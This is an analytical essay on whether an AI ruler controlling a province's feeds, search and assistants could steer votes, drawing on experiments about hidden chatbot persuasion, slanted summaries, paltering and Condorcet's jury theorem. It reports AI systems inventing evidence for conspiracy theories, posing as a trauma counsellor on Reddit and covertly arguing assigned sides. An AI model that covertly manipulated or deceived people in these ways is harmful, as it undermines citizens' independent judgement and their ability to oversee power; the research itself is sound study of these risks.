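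A summary can also shift opinion when nobody has asked for a slant. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests for ethnic studies. Some read Wikipedia's version and others read one by GPT-4o, and all the versions were factually accurate. People who read GPT-4o's default version gave more liberal answers about strikes and school curricula than Wikipedia's readers, by 0.14 SD. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o for a liberal framing, the difference was 0.28 SD and appeared among liberal, moderate and conservative readers alike. A conservative framing moved opinion 0.13 SD the other way, mainly among readers who were already conservative.

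Readers seldom check an AI summary by opening its sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 Americans for a month and found that they clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to Google's AI summaries. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes an experiment in which links and citations made people trust AI search results more, even when the citations were wrong or invented. Citations may therefore increase trust even among readers who never open them.

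AI answers can also widen what people read. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment from late 2024 with 37,561 readers who searched *The Washington Post*'s website. Some got the usual list of articles, and others also got an AI answer above it that cited up to five articles. Readers with AI answers took in 69% more information on the most widely read topics and also covered a broader range of less popular ones. If an AI ruler's search engine worked like this, people in the province would have more in common to discuss.

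But nearly all of the gain in common ground came from the AI's own text. Counting only the articles people opened, 35% of readers with AI answers encountered at least one of the widely read topics, slightly fewer than the 37% without. When Lee and colleagues counted the answers as well, the figure rose to 55%. The experiment didn't measure how the answers presented the topics or what readers concluded. If more people learn about the same topics from a single system's summaries, they also share whatever slant those summaries have. The discussion could be slanted in this way without seeming any worse to the people in it. In two experiments on simulated social media, AI summaries improved the quality of people's comments (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026, *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*).

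### Small shifts across many topics and years

The experiments used different scales, but standard deviations allow a rough comparison.

| What the researchers changed | Length of exposure | Shift (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking on three platforms | six months | 0.03 |
| X's algorithm, switched on | seven weeks | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| Hostile posts, moved down the feed | one week | about 0.1 |
| Framing of AI history summaries | two short texts | 0.13 to 0.28 |
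| Slanted AI summary of search results | one page | about 0.25 |
| Biased writing assistant | one short essay | about 0.4 |

The figures for the hostile posts and the writing assistant are approximate conversions, based on assumed standard deviations (SD) of about 20 degrees for ratings of the other party and slightly more than one point for answers on the five-point scale. Converted the same way, a ten-point shift from a persuasive conversation would be about 0.35 SD.

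The largest shifts come from the shortest exposures. The short experiments asked for people's opinions minutes after showing them one-sided material, often on topics they rarely thought about. In the feed experiments, the feeds had to compete with everything else in people's lives, and some of these experiments measured feelings about political parties, which are hard to change. So the results probably don't mean that a single essay has more power than six months of feeds. The X experiment suggests that views on current events move more easily than party loyalty does. A new dispute about wells would be closer to a current event.

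Even a small shift in opinion can decide a close vote. If opinions follow a bell curve and the public is evenly divided, a shift of 0.12 SD moves about five people in every hundred from one side to the other. In the schoolteacher's province, where 45% would support household rationing without steering, the same shift would raise support to just under 50%.

A ruler that could do this on every topic would need only small shifts in opinion to change many outcomes. Suppose that, without steering, support for the ruler's side would be spread evenly between 30% and 70% across disputes. A five-point shift would turn a loss into a win wherever support starts between 45% and 50%, which is one dispute in eight. Most public decisions would still follow the citizens' own reasons, and it would be hard to tell from a single vote whether steering had decided it.

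Estimating how these shifts add up over years is much more speculative. If steering moved opinion on an evenly divided question by 0.1 SD each year and none of the shift faded, support would reach 84% after ten years. With the same yearly shift, if only 40% of the accumulated change survived from one year to the next, support would level off at about 57%. The experiments don't show which is closer to the truth.

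Some evidence suggests that influence can build on itself. Users of X followed new accounts that kept influencing them, so letting people choose their own ranking later might not undo the effects of an earlier one. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad. Their slight initial bias faded with practice, but they became more biased after 300 rounds of seeing a biased AI's answers. However, judging faces is very different from forming a view on water policy, and the six-month feed experiment found no sign that influence grew steadily.

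Experiments on individuals also don't measure what happens when a whole society uses the same system. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that a ranking algorithm can change what people write by rewarding some kinds of post more than others. If calm posts about the water plan reached more readers, people who wanted an audience would learn to write calmly, and their neighbours would see calmer posts even in a chronological feed. Partly for this reason, Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would have more effect if a platform adopted them for everyone. The combined effect of several tools could also be smaller than the sum of their separate effects, since a citizen whose opinion the feed has already changed may not change it much more when the search engine and the writing assistant favour the same view.

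## Why is AI persuasion weak in ordinary use, and would a ruler face the same limits?

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers choose the topic and pay people to focus on it. In ordinary life, people ask a chatbot for a recipe or help with a spreadsheet, and anyone who wants to use the chatbot to change their political views has to wait for politics to come up or have the chatbot raise it unprompted.

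In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, from baseball to sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). People soon noticed. On 17 May *The New York Times* ran a column by Zeynep Tufekci under a headline that described the chatbot's breakdown as lasting "one hilarious, terrifying day".

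Grok's interruptions were clumsy steering. A more careful company could tell its chatbot to wait until the subject came up and then slightly favor one side. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested how effective that would be.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The researchers built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and most of ChatGPT's other features, and emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The people who signed up spent four weeks getting used to it by doing paid tasks such as planning trips. In August 2026 they randomly divided 3,160 of these people into groups.

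For 1,422 people, the researchers gave the chatbot a hidden instruction to argue against that person's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted, such as when someone was already talking about jobs, taxes or automation. The other 1,738 people used the same chatbot without the instruction. The researchers assigned 632 of these to a single conversation, during the final survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. About four-fifths of the 632 answered that survey.

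The eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 SD, with a plausible range of zero to 0.07. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD. Velez and colleagues estimated that in a referendum on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden arguments by one, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

The researchers chose basic income, a topic that should have favoured the hidden chatbot because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday questions about money and work. They expected nearly everyone in the group to come across it, but after five weeks only a third had.

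So the researchers put an economics story at the top of each user's daily news digest and, a week later, added suggested economic and financial topics to the home page. Everyone in the experiment got both features, though they could still talk about whatever they liked. Within three weeks of the first change, the share who had come across basic income rose to 60%, which would have taken another 11 weeks at the earlier pace. Even so, 40% never encountered the topic, and the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations.

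### Too few openings, or too little argument?

People who met the argument moved much less than people in the open conversation, so rare exposure was not the only reason the effect was small. The instruction led the chatbot to argue its assigned side at least once with about half of the people who answered the final survey. Attributing the whole effect to that half doubles it to 0.068 SD, which is still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

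Timing explains some of the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation right after it ended, but a remark about basic income might have been weeks old by the time of the final survey. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the previous 24 hours, the hidden instruction had an effect of 0.099 SD. This comparison is less reliable because people's own behaviour determined whether they were in that group. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but dropped it, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

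The hidden chatbot's arguments were also short. In a typical conversation where it raised basic income, the sentences that named the policy totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier habits suggested they would give the chatbot many openings heard its case more than twice as often as people expected to give it few, but they were no more persuaded.

In a side test, the same platform shifted opinion when people were discussing the subject with it. During the four weeks participants had to get used to the platform, the researchers paid them to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, it had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the other half it gave a balanced account. The slanted version shifted opinion by 0.17 SD. The difference fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to 0.03 SD after nine,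 which was too small to detect.

| What people received | Shift (SD) |
|---|---|
| Hidden remarks over eight weeks, whole group | 0.034 |
| Hidden remarks, counting only people the chatbot argued with | 0.068 |
| Hidden remarks, people with an opening in the last day | 0.099 |
| Assigned discussion of social media with a hidden slant | 0.17 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 |

The slant in the social media test was as secret as the one on basic income, so secrecy alone doesn't make persuasion weak. The chatbot had more effect when the person was paying attention to the subject and the chatbot had room to develop an argument.

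### Campaign spending in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 gave campaigns a chance to use AI on people who had not signed up for an experiment. According to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), that spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. Tadepalli traces the $187 million to the Wesleyan Media Project, an American research group that tracks political advertising. The project's earlier count, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), found at least 164 such ads and just under $80 million in spending by early September. The count relied on news reports, AI disclaimers and visible signs of AI, so it missed ads that showed none of these. The project calls its figure an undercount.

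The spending seems to have had little effect. The Republicans lost badly, and their strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). James Talarico, one of the candidates most often targeted by deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas.

Tadepalli puts most weight on the polls. If the ads had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, according to a *Washington Post* report he cites, polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This suggests the ads had little effect, but polls go wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. An AI-generated ad is also just a cheaply made video. It can't answer a viewer's objections, so its failure is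 weak evidence about the conversations that proved so persuasive in experiments.

Some campaigns did try conversation. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who calls himself "personally pretty against AI", used chatbots to text voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Such systems can hold thousands of conversations in a day. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the texting business expected a revolution, while others thought political texts were an annoyance that AI would not improve.

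Tadepalli takes one campaign's results from the CBS report. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and between a tenth and a fifth of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 targeted voters, that is 1,700 who replied and between 170 and 340 who stayed. If everyone who stayed were as persuadable as the people in Velez's open conversation, a shift of 21 points among them would change between 36 and 71 votes.

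### Influence operations and a forum for changing minds

Governments that run covert influence operations have fewer scruples than campaigns, but they have had the same trouble finding an audience. Since 2024, OpenAI has reported on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation spreads among real audiences. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

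These were early operations with older models, and OpenAI could report only the ones it had caught, so its reports would omit any that fooled everyone. Still, if successful operations were common, it would be odd for the known cases to have failed so completely.

A test on Reddit went very differently. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Linch reports that the accounts, which used GPT-4o, ranked around the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing minds. They also lied freely, for instance by posing as a trauma counsellor. The experiment was probably unethical, since nobody had agreed to take part. It shows that AI can persuade people outside a laboratory, but everyone on that forum had come for an argument and was ready to read one.

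### Limits a ruler could remove

Simon concludes that being able to persuade people is a long way from influencing them. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and says that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is modest because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which remains even when the persuasion itself is cheap.

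An AI ruler already reaches the people of the province, even those with no interest in politics, because they use its feed, search engine and writing assistant every day. Tadepalli says his evidence doesn't cover an AI that controls a platform and could manipulate what it recommends, which is the kind of AI the schoolteacher faces.

Velez's digest story and suggested topics were a small version of the same power. They contained no argument about basic income and left people free to talk about anything, but they helped nearly double the number who encountered the chatbot's case. The ruler could do this all year and on any subject. It could also create openings by governing, since every water bill, shortage warning and application for a larger allowance gives it a natural reason to bring up rationing.

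People would probably raise the subject themselves, too, because they would have to ask the AI ruler how much water they may use. Americans don't vote through Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and few of them bring up elections with it. Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues show that elections and voting came up in roughly 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, about six weeks before the midterms. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would discuss the election about once in 20 weeks.

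The ruler could even persuade people openly. Velez and colleagues think that a company would have to argue openly to have much effect, and that customers and regulators would then object. A ruler faces neither problem if it is the regulator and people have no other provider. It could announce that it favours rationing by household and ask each resident to discuss it for ten minutes before applying for an allowance. This would not violate formal freedom of speech, which protects what people say but doesn't give them a right not to listen.

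Suppose that 55% of the province's voters oppose household rationing and 45% support it, and that each opponent has one open conversation as effective as Velez's. About 12 of every 55 opponents would change sides, and the ruler would win 57% to 43%. It could win the same way on any question where its side started with at least 37% support. The ruler would need no more skill than the chatbots of 2026 already have, but it would need everyone's attention shortly before the vote.

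It also requires that nobody is doing the same for the other side. In an election, two parties advertise against each other and much of the effect cancels out. Voters in Velez's experiment also had newspapers, friends and other chatbots. The ruler faces less competition because it decides who sees the schoolteacher's essay.

The ruler would also have more than eight weeks, though it is unclear how much the extra time would help. In Velez's weekly surveys, the effect of the hidden remarks didn't grow, but few people had heard more than one or two of them. The social media test is a better guide to what repetition might do. About 60% of its effect remained after three weeks. If the ruler repeated such a conversation every three weeks and each worked as well as the first, the shift would eventually reach about 0.42 SD just after each conversation and fall to 0.25 SD before the next. On an evenly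 divided question, support would swing between about 60% and 66%. But people might well get bored of the same case, and later conversations would then have less effect.

### Limits that might remain

Even when people pay attention to an argument, they hold on to opinions that are part of who they are. On X, switching on the algorithm changed users' views on current events but not their party loyalties, and Velez and colleagues would expect hidden persuasion to have even less effect on a polarised issue than it had on basic income. This attachment protects people from persuasion more on old questions than on new ones. Nobody in the province grew up as a supporter of rationing by person, but a farmer might come to see the plan as an attack on farming families, which would make him much harder to persuade. A ruler that wanted to keep him persuadable would therefore try to talk about litres and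 not about farmers.

Identities also change between generations. An online essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, points out that ideologies now lose followers and change as people pass them on, and suggests that highly persuasive AI could prevent much of this. A ruler that helped to educate children would have some influence over which loyalties they defended as adults.

Direct experience may be a firmer limit. If the taps run dry every Thursday, no summary will convince the schoolteacher's family that they have enough water. Velez's social media test offers a hint of this. The slanted chatbot had a clear effect on whether people thought scientists agree that social media is harmful, which was still visible eight weeks later. It had no detectable effect on whether they thought social media helps people stay connected to friends and family, which they could judge from their own lives. Other explanations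 are possible. For example, the instruction may have had little to add on friends and family because most people already know that argument.

However, people learn from experience only about their own taps. The family can't tell whether rationing by person would have left their neighbours worse off, or whether the drought, the plan or a leaking main is to blame. For that they depend on other people's reports, which reach them through the ruler's channels.

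Suspicion might also protect them. Even the restrained remarks about basic income made people slightly more inclined than the comparison group to call the chatbot biased and to feel that it was trying to persuade them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to keep using it or recommend it, but they hadn't used it less during the experiment, and their trust in it hadn't fallen.

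But people can notice persuasion and still be persuaded. Participants in the open conversation found it far more biased (by 1.28 SD) than participants in a neutral chat found theirs, yet it was ten times as effective as the hidden remarks. Velez and colleagues cite other research suggesting that people are less persuaded by a chatbot they think is politically biased, so suspicion probably reduces the effect without removing it. Suspicion matters more when people can switch to another assistant, as a ChatGPT user who feels manipulated can switch to Gemini. A citizen who stops trusting the ruler's assistant can get an independent answer about the wells only if someone else is able to provide one.

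Knowing that they are talking to a machine doesn't seem to make people harder to persuade either. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they assumed its position was fixed and saw no point in trying to change it. People might argue harder with an AI ruler, since changing its mind would change its plans.

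Citizens who discovered that the ruler had secretly steered them for years would probably react more strongly than Velez's participants did to a few remarks. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes how people who realise they have been manipulated feel "played" and can no longer make sense of their own motives. Some might stop listening to any argument from outside their own group. *Risks from AI persuasion* predicts that people who fear manipulation will restrict themselves and their children to material that matches their beliefs. This would make it harder for the ruler to steer them, but also for the schoolteacher to reach them with three good arguments.

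### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

These limits would matter less if a superintelligence could find words that nobody could resist. But some people think persuasion has a ceiling that no amount of intelligence can raise much.

The contest between AI and champion debaters gives them some support, since Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's lead to the speed and volume of its information. People will read only so much in a day. The debaters, after years of practice, shifted opinions only about twice as much as ordinary members of the public did, so a great deal of skill seems to bring only a moderate gain.

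Argument can do little to settle some disagreements, because people's interests differ. The schoolteacher, who has five children, and a pensioner who lives alone could agree on every fact about the wells and still want different plans. There is also a mathematical limit to how often the ruler can persuade people who reason correctly and know how it chooses its evidence. In the pilot schemes example, that limit was 60% of measures, and a more intelligent ruler could not have raised it.

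Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, argues that AI could become much more persuasive than the best human persuaders without hypnosis or impossibly good arguments. Linch compares it with people such as Bill Clinton in politics, Zhou Enlai in diplomacy and the founders of great religions, who changed far more minds than any canvasser. They did it over years, through relationships, followers and a sense of what other people would do. Linch therefore counts as persuasion many things that a debating contest leaves out, including selecting true facts, choosing which experiments to run and changing what people think their neighbours believe.

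An online post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, adds that an AI could also influence a person's friends and allies, and nearly all the information that person sees. The post expresses doubt that the truth would win out, since people rarely change their minds when many people they trust believe otherwise.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. The effect of a single message on a reader could be limited even if the effect of choosing everything she reads is not. In the example of the 20 reports on the water plans, selection alone made the reader almost certain, though no single report became more convincing. The mathematical limit doesn't help her much either, because it assumes that she allows for how the ruler chose the reports, and Enke's experiments suggest that many people don't.

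Present data can't show whether a superintelligent ruler would face the same limits. Researchers have tested only persuaders within the human range or not far above it, and even if persuasiveness levels off there, it could rise again at higher levels of ability. Linch judged that in the laboratory, the AI systems of mid-2026 were somewhere between professionals and the best humans at persuasion, and in the real world, somewhere between ordinary people and professionals. If the systems were already much better than people at persuasion, one might expect salespeople and marketers to have adopted them unusually fast, but they had not.

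Real-world results combine how many people a message reached with how much it changed their views, so weak results don't establish an upper limit on AI persuasion. If 1.7% of voters reply to a campaign's chatbot, it could not shift the result by more than 1.7 points even if it convinced all of them. The election returns would look almost the same whether the chatbot was barely persuasive or irresistible. To tell the difference, researchers would have to give an AI control over most of what people read for several years and let it mislead them, which no ethics board would approve.

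## Can citizens correct the steering by arguing back?

In 1919 Anita Whitney attended a meeting in Oakland to organise a branch of the Communist Party. A California court convicted her under a law against joining groups that called for crime or violence to bring about political change, and the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1927. Justice Louis Brandeis agreed with the result, partly because Whitney had not raised the right objection at her trial, but his separate opinion became far better known than the ruling. In the passage reprinted on the National Constitution Center's *Whitney v. California* page, he argues that if there is time to expose falsehoods through discussion, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence".

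Arguing back seems well suited to the schoolteacher's province, where the ruler silences nobody. If the ruler summarises the schoolteacher's essay unfairly, he can write to complain, and his neighbours can write better summaries.

Brandeis himself said that answering false speech with more speech requires time, and a ruler that changes people's minds in the last days before a vote leaves little of it. The remedy also assumes that people hear the reply and that a true reply has some advantage over a false one. It works much better if people make different mistakes, because they can then catch each other's.

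### Who hears the reply?

The legal scholar Tim Wu argues in *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* (2017) that listeners' attention is now scarce and speech is not. American free speech law took shape in the 1920s, when few people could publish. Judges assumed that listeners had time to consider what those few wrote, and that the main danger came from governments punishing speakers. Now that almost anyone can publish, targeting listeners is a more effective way to control a debate than punishing speakers.

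Wu notes that governments were already doing this in Brandeis's day. During the First World War, the United States prosecuted dissidents and also ran a propaganda agency with more than 150,000 staff, which used posters, films, telegrams and material supplied to newspapers. Brandeis and a few other judges developed the modern law of free speech in response to the prosecutions. The courts never examined the propaganda, though Wu thinks it probably influenced wartime speech more than the prosecutions did. American law still generally treats such campaigns as the government's own speech, which the First Amendment hardly limits. If it treated an AI ruler the same way, it would protect both the teacher's right to publish his essay and the ruler's freedom to answer it in every home in the province.

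The teacher can complain about the summary, but his complaint has to reach people through the same channels as the essay, where the ruler's systems can summarise it too.

More speech may even help the ruler. Suppose people in the province write 1,000 comments a day on the water plan, and the ruler picks ten for each reader to see. If the teacher's friends persuade everyone to write twice as much, readers still see ten, but the ruler has 2,000 to choose from. It can more easily find eight excellent comments in favour of its plan and two feeble ones against. Large numbers of comments can also hide the genuine ones. In 2017, Wu reports, someone used bots and the stolen identities of more than 100,000 people to send an American regulator comments opposing its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic.

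Geoffrey Stone, another legal scholar, disputes the word "obsolete" in a reply published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. He argues that the problems Wu describes have become so important only because the First Amendment has dealt with the older ones. He has a point, since a teacher in prison couldn't publish an essay for the ruler to summarise. But protecting speakers doesn't give them an audience. In a 2012 case about Italian television, cited by Abiri and Towfigh (2026) in *Epistemic Subordination*, the European Court of Human Rights held that formal access to a channel is not enough, and that democracy also requires the programmes as a whole to reflect the variety of opinion in society.

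### Does truth have an advantage?

People who do hear the reply may change their minds. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello and colleagues tested whether an AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. One participant suspected that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and put the chance of this at 49%. GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. In a second conversation, the AI rebutted the false claims, and the participant's confidence fell to 10%.

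That case was extreme, but the averages moved in the same directions. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for a conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against one. The difference in size between the two effects was too small to distinguish from chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results. Participants also rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked them.

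The truth did produce large changes of mind more often. Debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promotion.

Corrections also worked well, cutting belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment and leaving people almost six points less convinced than before they talked to the AI. This strongly supports Brandeis, but the conditions were ideal. Everyone the AI had misled got an immediate correction, in a private conversation that addressed the specific false claims they had heard. The teacher doesn't know what the ruler told each of his neighbours, so he could publish only a general warning. General warnings about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its effect.

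In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its effect when promoting conspiracies fell to 4.6 points, while debunking still moved people by 11. The instruction worked partly because, in about 15% of the conversations, the AI did not really argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. It could still emphasise suggestive facts and leave out the context, which the researchers call *paltering*.

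Paltering is harder to answer than lying, because there is no false claim for a critic to expose. An accuracy rule would also have less effect in the water dispute than it did in this study. About nine in ten of the theories participants named were false, so accurate evidence mostly counted against them. The water plan has ten true reports on each side, so a ruler could still select reports that favor either side without saying anything false.

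In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in conspiracies by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. So whether the truth had an advantage depended heavily on how a company had built its model. The people of the province would likewise depend on how someone had built the ruler.

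In the fourth experiment, people also drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After the AI debunked the theory, the proportion who would probably share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would probably share one opposing it rose by 22. When the AI promoted the theory, the proportion willing to share a supporting post rose by less than nine points, whichever model was used. People apparently hesitate to pass on a claim that might be false, even if they have come to believe it.

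If that happened in real discussions, corrections would spread further than errors, and citizens might gradually undo a falsehood the ruler had spread. But nobody in the experiment published anything. Sharing a conspiracy theory can also damage a person's reputation in a way that supporting a water plan can't. A farmer who had heard only one side of the argument would have no reason to be embarrassed about repeating it.

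### The wisdom of 1,001 voters

Public discussion can work even if people don't win every argument. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet proved that a large group of mediocre judges can be very reliable. His *jury theorem* applies to questions with two possible answers, one of which is correct. If all voters have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, then the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

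Suppose 1,001 people in the province vote on whether household rationing would keep the wells from running dry before spring, and each is right 60% of the time. On average, about 601 will answer correctly. The majority is wrong only if, by chance, 500 or fewer answer correctly, which happens less than once in ten billion such votes.

But the theorem is less reassuring if the voters share a source of error. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but it doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that anything that influences many voters at once, such as the same witness or a hot courtroom, tends to make them right or wrong together. So even in a free society, a huge crowd with misleading evidence will usually be misled.

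In one standard model, each voter follows an opinion leader with probability π (the notation in Karge's 2026 paper *Bridging Dependence*) and otherwise relies on her own judgement, which is right with probability *p*. When the leader is wrong, she votes correctly only if she ignores the leader and judges correctly herself, which happens with probability *p*(1 − π).

If the leader is wrong and one voter in six follows the leader, the chance that a given voter is right is 60% × 5/6, or 50%. The majority of the 1,001 voters is then no more reliable than a coin toss. If more of them follow the leader, the majority will probably be wrong.

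| Share who follow a wrong source | Chance each voter is right | Chance the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 54% | 99% |
| One in six | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 48% | 10% |
| 25% | 45% | less than 0.1% |

With a million voters, the change is much more abrupt. Almost as soon as the share of followers passes one in six, the majority is wrong whenever the source is wrong, so its decisions are no more reliable than the source's. This happens even though about five in six voters still think for themselves.

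The leader's influence would also be hard to notice. Karge shows that when the leader and the voters are equally competent, the correlation between any two votes is π², where π is the probability that a voter follows the leader. If one in six follows, the correlation is less than 0.03. Two neighbours who compared their answers to 100 such questions would agree on about 53, instead of the 52 expected if their votes were independent.

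Estlund (1994) argues in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that voters who have opinion leaders can still be independent. In Karge's model, for example, voters' errors are independent once we take the leader's answer as given. But when the leader is wrong, each voter above the one-in-six threshold is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding more independent voters makes a wrong majority decision more likely.

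In this example, a steering ruler would have to lower the share of correct votes by ten percentage points, from 60% to 50%, to make the majority no more reliable than a coin toss. A single open conversation with a persuasive chatbot moved a hypothetical referendum by 21 points, which would be more than enough if nobody argued the other side. Eight weeks of hidden remarks moved it by about one point, which would leave the majority almost certain to be right. X's algorithm shifted about five people in every hundred, which would not be enough here but would be if only 55% of votes were correct to begin with.

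Arguing back can help in two ways. If the teacher's essay improved people's judgment so that each was right 70% of the time, the ruler would need more than two followers in every seven voters to swing the majority. People who distrust the ruler on principle can also protect the majority. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) notes that some kinds of negative correlation between voters make a majority more reliable. Suppose one voter in six always sides with the ruler and another always votes against it. These two groups cancel out, even if the opponents never have a good argument, and the other two-thirds, who are right 60% of the time, decide the vote correctly.

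The theorem applies only to the parts of the dispute that have a correct answer, such as when the wells will run dry. A pensioner who wants more water for people living alone may not be mistaken about anything.

### Do shared tools make people think alike?

Citizens can make the same errors without following anyone's advice if they use the same tool to look things up and write down what they think. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that as people use language models for writing, coming up with ideas and conversation, their perspectives narrow and reflect less of their own experience. It cites studies finding that models mainly reproduce mainstream or socially approved opinions, but adds that nobody yet knows how faithfully models reflect the real range of human views.

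Abiri and Towfigh attribute the narrowing to how companies build the models. Developers train them largely on text from the internet, where English and Western assumptions dominate. Training compresses this text into billions of numbers, and nobody can trace a particular assumption back to its source or remove it. Later training to make a model fair changes its answers but leaves those assumptions in place. They argue that minority ways of thinking are therefore "not censored but absorbed". A religious school can choose its own library, but it can't afford the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train its own model.

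Suppose that in some villages in the province, each family has always drawn water from the common well on its own day. A farmer defends this custom in a comment, and his writing assistant suggests calling it "a preference for flexible scheduling". If hundreds of villagers accept similar wording, readers may see their comments as minor requests about how to run one of the two official plans, and overlook a third plan that no one has rejected.

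*Epistemic Subordination* is a legal argument, however, and does not measure how far a public's opinions have narrowed. Current models can also explain minority views quite well when asked, so the narrowing may depend on how often people accept the first answer. Experiments on AI and public discussion have had mixed results. Biased autocomplete moved writers towards the same position, which would narrow opinion if everyone used it. But readers who got AI answers on *The Washington Post*'s website covered a wider range of topics than those who got only a list of articles. There is little direct evidence on whether people who share an AI tool for years end up with a narrower range of opinions.

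If they did, arguing back would become less useful as well as less common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deliberation as a way of sharing sources. People with different information and ways of reasoning gain more to draw on by talking, but people who rely on the same sources have little to give each other. The villagers could talk about water all winter, but if everything they knew about it came from the ruler's assistant, they would mostly be repeating its answers.

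### Can rival advisers expose the ruler?

Citizens might do better if they had their own AI to argue back for them. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) study several persuaders who each decide what to investigate. They find that more competition between the persuaders tends to bring out more information, which gives some reason for optimism.

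In the earlier pilot schemes, the ruler won support for 60 measures, 30 good and 30 bad, because people would support a measure if it had at least a 50% chance of being good.

A rival adviser might want people to reject every measure. It could investigate the 60 and prove that one of them is good. The public would support that one but reject the other 59, because 29 of them are good and 30 are bad, which gives each a chance of just over 49% of being good. The ruler could respond by proving that one of the 59 is bad. That would leave 29 good and 29 bad, and the public would support all 58 again. The rival could then prove that another measure is good, and so on.

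Neither adviser can safely stop while any doubt remains, because the other would gain by revealing a little more. They end up sorting all the measures into good and bad, so the public decides correctly 100 times out of 100 instead of 70. The advisers don't have to be honest by nature or care about the public, as long as they want opposite things.

The result depends on conditions that an AI ruler could easily prevent without banning anyone. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, every persuader can run any investigation and link it in any way to the others' investigations. Persuaders can withhold what they find, but anything they report is verifiable. They also need to disagree, because two persuaders who both want the public to approve the measures would have no reason to expose the bad ones.

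A rival that gets its facts from the ruler does not meet these conditions. To prove that a measure is good or bad, it has to learn something about the measure that the ruler has not revealed. If all the data on groundwater come from the ruler's gauges, the rival can check the ruler's arithmetic and criticise its choice of charts, but it can't discover that a gauge is wrong. The teacher's table of local well levels would be more useful to it than a second copy of the official figures.

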